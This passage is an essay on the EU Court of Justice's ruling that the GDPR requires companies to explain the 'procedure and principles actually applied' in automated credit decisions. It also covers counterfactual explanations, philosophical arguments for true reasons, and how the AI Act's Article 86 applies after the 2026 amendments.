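The Vienna court also suspected that the company had given CK false information. The score the company sent her indicated very good credit, yet the check behind the refusal had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay 10 euros a month. The court reasoned that if people can't verify an explanation, any company could give an incorrect one. It asked the Court of Justice how much a company has to disclose, and whether the person must be able to check it.

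### Accurate and simple

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. The word used for "meaningful" varies between the law's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian uses one for "relevant", and the English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be relevant as well as easy to understand.

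The judgment requires an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. If the refusal was based on a different profile from the one CK had seen, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had produced the profile behind the refusal, and an accurate explanation of the other profile would not be enough.

The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, though these are among the most exact explanations a company could offer. A printout of a neural network's weights would therefore fail, even if Erasmus and colleagues are right to call it an explanation. The Court also held that a system's complexity does not remove the company's duty to explain. Suzuki and Wang's theorem doesn't remove that duty either, because it concerns complete explanations, which the Court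 does not require.

The judgment leaves open how closely an approximation must match the system it explains. LIME's line for the bank's loan model adds where the bank multiplies, so it misdescribes the procedure the bank applied, though it correctly shows that income and debt mattered. A strict reading of the judgment would rule out such an explanation. But the Court wants people to understand which of their data the company used, and it says that in a case like CK's, a national court could accept an explanation of how much different data would have changed the result. This suggests that an explanation may only need to be faithful to the inputs used, with an outline of the internal steps.

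A company that uses a neural network may not know which inputs drove a particular score. The judgment does not cover this situation, but it seems to leave the company a choice between running tests until it can name those inputs and using a simpler model.

### Who can check the explanation

The Court answered the question about checking together with two broader ones. It said that another part of the same article lets people check their personal data, but it did not say that they must be able to verify an explanation. Even if the data are correct, the company can still misdescribe the calculation that uses them.

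One person's result is rarely enough to expose a false account. In the example with three factors, suppose the company swaps two values and tells the customer she got 10 for age and 60 for address. The average is still 40, so the false account fits her score as well as the true one. The remedy from the Vienna court's expert was to give CK a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Suppose the list includes someone of the same age and sex who lives elsewhere and scored 70. Under the true account, this person got 100 for address, and (60 + 50 + 100)/3 is 70. Under the false one, the highest possible score for someone of that age and sex is (10 + 50 + 100)/3, or about 53, so the company's account must be wrong.

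Such a list contains other people's data, and the formula may be a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that wants to keep something secret must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The Vienna court had suggested that whoever receives the material could also check whether the company's explanation is accurate. The Court of Justice mentions only the weighing of interests, but an official who has the formula could easily compare the explanation with it. This may be the only realistic check for many people, because CK's case took more than five years to get from the first ruling in her favour to the Court of Justice's judgment.

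A later ruling limits the right of access in another way. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access* reports that on 19 March 2026 the Court ruled in a case about a German optician, Brillen Rottler, which had refused a man access to data he had entered in a form on its website. The Court held that a company may refuse a request if the person's only aim is to claim damages under the GDPR. The case did not involve an automated decision, but the right to an explanation is part of the same right of access, so companies may try to use the ruling against people who ask for an explanation.

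### Choosing which change to mention

A counterfactual explanation describes how different data would have changed the result. Software can find one by changing a person's data and rerunning the model until the decision flips, and it usually looks for the smallest change that works.

Suppose a credit agency starts every customer at 100 points. It takes off 25 if many people in the customer's postcode have failed to pay their bills, 15 for each bill the customer has left unpaid in the past year, and 6 for each year short of five at the current address. Customers with at least 60 points get a phone contract. One customer lives in a penalized postcode, has one unpaid bill from the past year and moved in three years ago. She scores 100 − 25 − 15 − 12 = 48, so the agency turns her down. She would have got the contract if her postcode had carried no penalty, if she had paid the bill, or if she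 had lived at her address for two more years.

| If this had been different | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | Refused |
| A postcode without the deduction | 73 | Accepted |
| No unpaid bill | 63 | Accepted |
| Two more years at the address | 60 | Accepted |

"You would have got the contract if you had lived at your address for two more years" is true of the model. But a customer who hears only this will probably think her short stay was the main problem, although it took 12 points off her score and her postcode took off 25. If most people in the penalized postcodes belong to one ethnic group, the company has left out the factor she would have most reason to challenge.

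Sullivan argues that these methods still idealize, although their supporters think they can't be accused of falsehood because the counterfactuals come from the original model and not from a stand-in. Her reason is that someone has to select a few changes from many possible ones, and the selection implies that these are the relevant ones. Asking for the smallest change doesn't make the selection neutral, because two years, one bill and a postcode have no common unit, and whoever writes the software has to decide how to compare them.

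The Court's wording offers a partial remedy. The Court refers to variation in the personal data that the company took into account, which could mean all of the data. The whole table would satisfy that reading and is short enough for anyone to follow. A model with 300 inputs would need a much longer table, and someone would again have to choose which rows to include.

### Understanding, contesting and reversing a decision

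The change a company should mention depends on what the person wants to do. Sullivan takes three purposes for counterfactual explanations from a 2018 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell: to understand why the system decided as it did, to contest the decision, or to learn what the person could do to get a different one. The third is known as recourse.

The customer needs to know all three deductions and their sizes to understand her refusal, but to contest it she needs to know about anything wrong or unfair. If she paid the bill on time, the 15-point deduction matters most to her, because correcting the record would give her 63 points. If she thinks the agency has no right to judge her by her neighbours, the postcode matters most.

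An explanation meant for recourse must name something she can change. Sullivan points out that it therefore cannot mention a person's race or gender, even when that is the biggest factor. Such an explanation can conceal bias even if everything it says is true.

Good advice also depends on facts outside the model. The table changes one item at a time, but in practice changing one item can change others. If the customer moves to a postcode without the deduction, her years at her address reset to zero, and she loses 30 points for that instead of 12. Her score would be 100 − 15 − 30 = 55, and the agency would turn her down again. Waiting works better than the table implies. After one more year in the same home, she has only one missing year and the old bill no longer counts, so she scores 100 − 25 − 6 = 69, provided that she pays her bills in the meantime. Someone who told her to wait two years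 would be describing the model correctly but giving her poor advice, because one year is enough.

Sullivan describes this as the difference between asking how an explanation relates to the model and asking how the model's inputs relate to the world. To answer the second question, a company needs to know how changing one of a person's circumstances affects the others. She cites a 2020 review which found that most methods for recourse aren't designed to provide such causal knowledge. Researchers also tend to test whether advice helps people understand the model, when they should test whether people can follow the advice.

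She would allow a company to omit or even distort the main reasons for a decision when it gives advice, as long as it makes clear that this is advice and not an explanation. That seems right for someone who only wants a phone. But telling the person only the easiest way to get accepted next time would not be enough under the GDPR. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision", which covers the first two purposes but not recourse.

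### Whether people are owed the true reason

Some philosophers think people would be entitled to the real reason even if no law said so. Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 for a moral right to explanation, and Sullivan finds the case for such a right convincing where decisions have a high impact. Fleisher says the person is owed a normative explanation, meaning the moral reasons for how someone has treated them. An institution that denies a person a loan, a job or their freedom must be able to justify the decision to them. To respect the person's right, it must give reasons that are true and that the person is in a position to understand.

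One practical argument for the truth condition is that a person who receives a false reason will contest the wrong thing. If the credit agency wrongly told the customer that her unpaid bill had lowered her score by 40 points, she might spend months disputing the bill and never ask about the postcode. The Court of Justice reasons similarly that people who don't understand why a decision went against them cannot make full use of their right to contest it. But Fleisher's claim is broader, since it would also apply to someone who didn't intend to contest anything.

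In one respect, this standard is no stricter than the one scientists use, although it may look stricter because Fleisher himself defends LIME's false linear equations as a way to understand a model. Understanding why a particular house burned down requires the truth about the cause, and a refusal is also a particular event. A normative explanation also does not have to describe the model's internal steps, because the customer is not wronged if nobody tells her the order in which the agency's computer subtracts the points.

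The moral standard is stricter about individual cases. A method that names the right reason for 95 refusals out of 100 may be good enough for an engineer, but it gives the other five people false reasons for their refusals.

It also requires more than a true account of the model. When the bank in Fleisher's example blames an applicant's low income, it claims both that income drove the decision and that low income indicates a risk of default. The second claim is about the world, and a faithful explanation of the model can't establish it. "The letter in the corner raised the score" is a true explanation of the X-ray program, but nobody could use it to justify a treatment. Fleisher counts it as a benefit of accurate explanations that they can reveal when no good justification exists.

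The two standards may also differ on what an explanation can leave out. Suppose another customer has the same postcode and the same three years at his address, but three unpaid bills. He scores 100 − 25 − 45 − 12 = 18. Without the 25-point postcode deduction he would have scored 43 and still been turned down, so the deduction alone did not change the decision. Under Strevens's rule, an explanation of the refusal could leave it out. But if it is wrong to mark people down for where they live, the agency has wronged this customer too, and he could reasonably say he was entitled to know.

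Giving a true reason often takes little effort, which weakens the objection that all this is too much to ask over a 10-euro phone contract and that most people would rather have useful advice. Fleisher's examples are of much larger losses, but the agency in this example already knows its own rules, and could send the customer the table along with the advice to wait a year.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

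Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies that use AI systems, the article applies when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes listed in an annex to the Act. The right covers most of that list, but not safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply.

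The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the AI Act refers to the system's role in a decision, so it can also help someone when an official makes the final decision after seeing a score. Its standard of accuracy is less explicit than the Court's phrase "actually applied". An explanation that misstated the system's role would presumably fail, but a company might satisfy the article by saying that a credit score was one of the main elements of the decision, without saying what had lowered the score.

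The person has to ask the organization that uses the system, which in a case like CK's might be the phone operator rather than the credit agency. According to the guide, the developer has to supply the information needed for an explanation in the instructions for use that Article 13 requires.

It is uncertain whether people can already use Article 86. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, says that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. *Article 113* of the amended Act sets 2 August 2026 as the general start date and lists exceptions. The exceptions for high-risk systems cover the first three sections of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also advises companies that the delay affects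 only their Chapter III obligations. On this reading, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026.

But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules apply to the systems on the Act's list only from 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), and the list includes credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A company could therefore argue that its scoring system does not yet count as high-risk, and that nobody can invoke Article 86 against it before that date.

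Even if that argument fails, the developer's duty to supply instructions under Article 13 of the Act has been postponed. For 16 months, a phone operator might have to explain a score to its customers while the company that built the scoring system had no duty under the Act to tell the operator how the system works. The amendment did not change the GDPR, so a customer turned down by an automated credit check can still demand to know the procedure and principles that the company actually applied.
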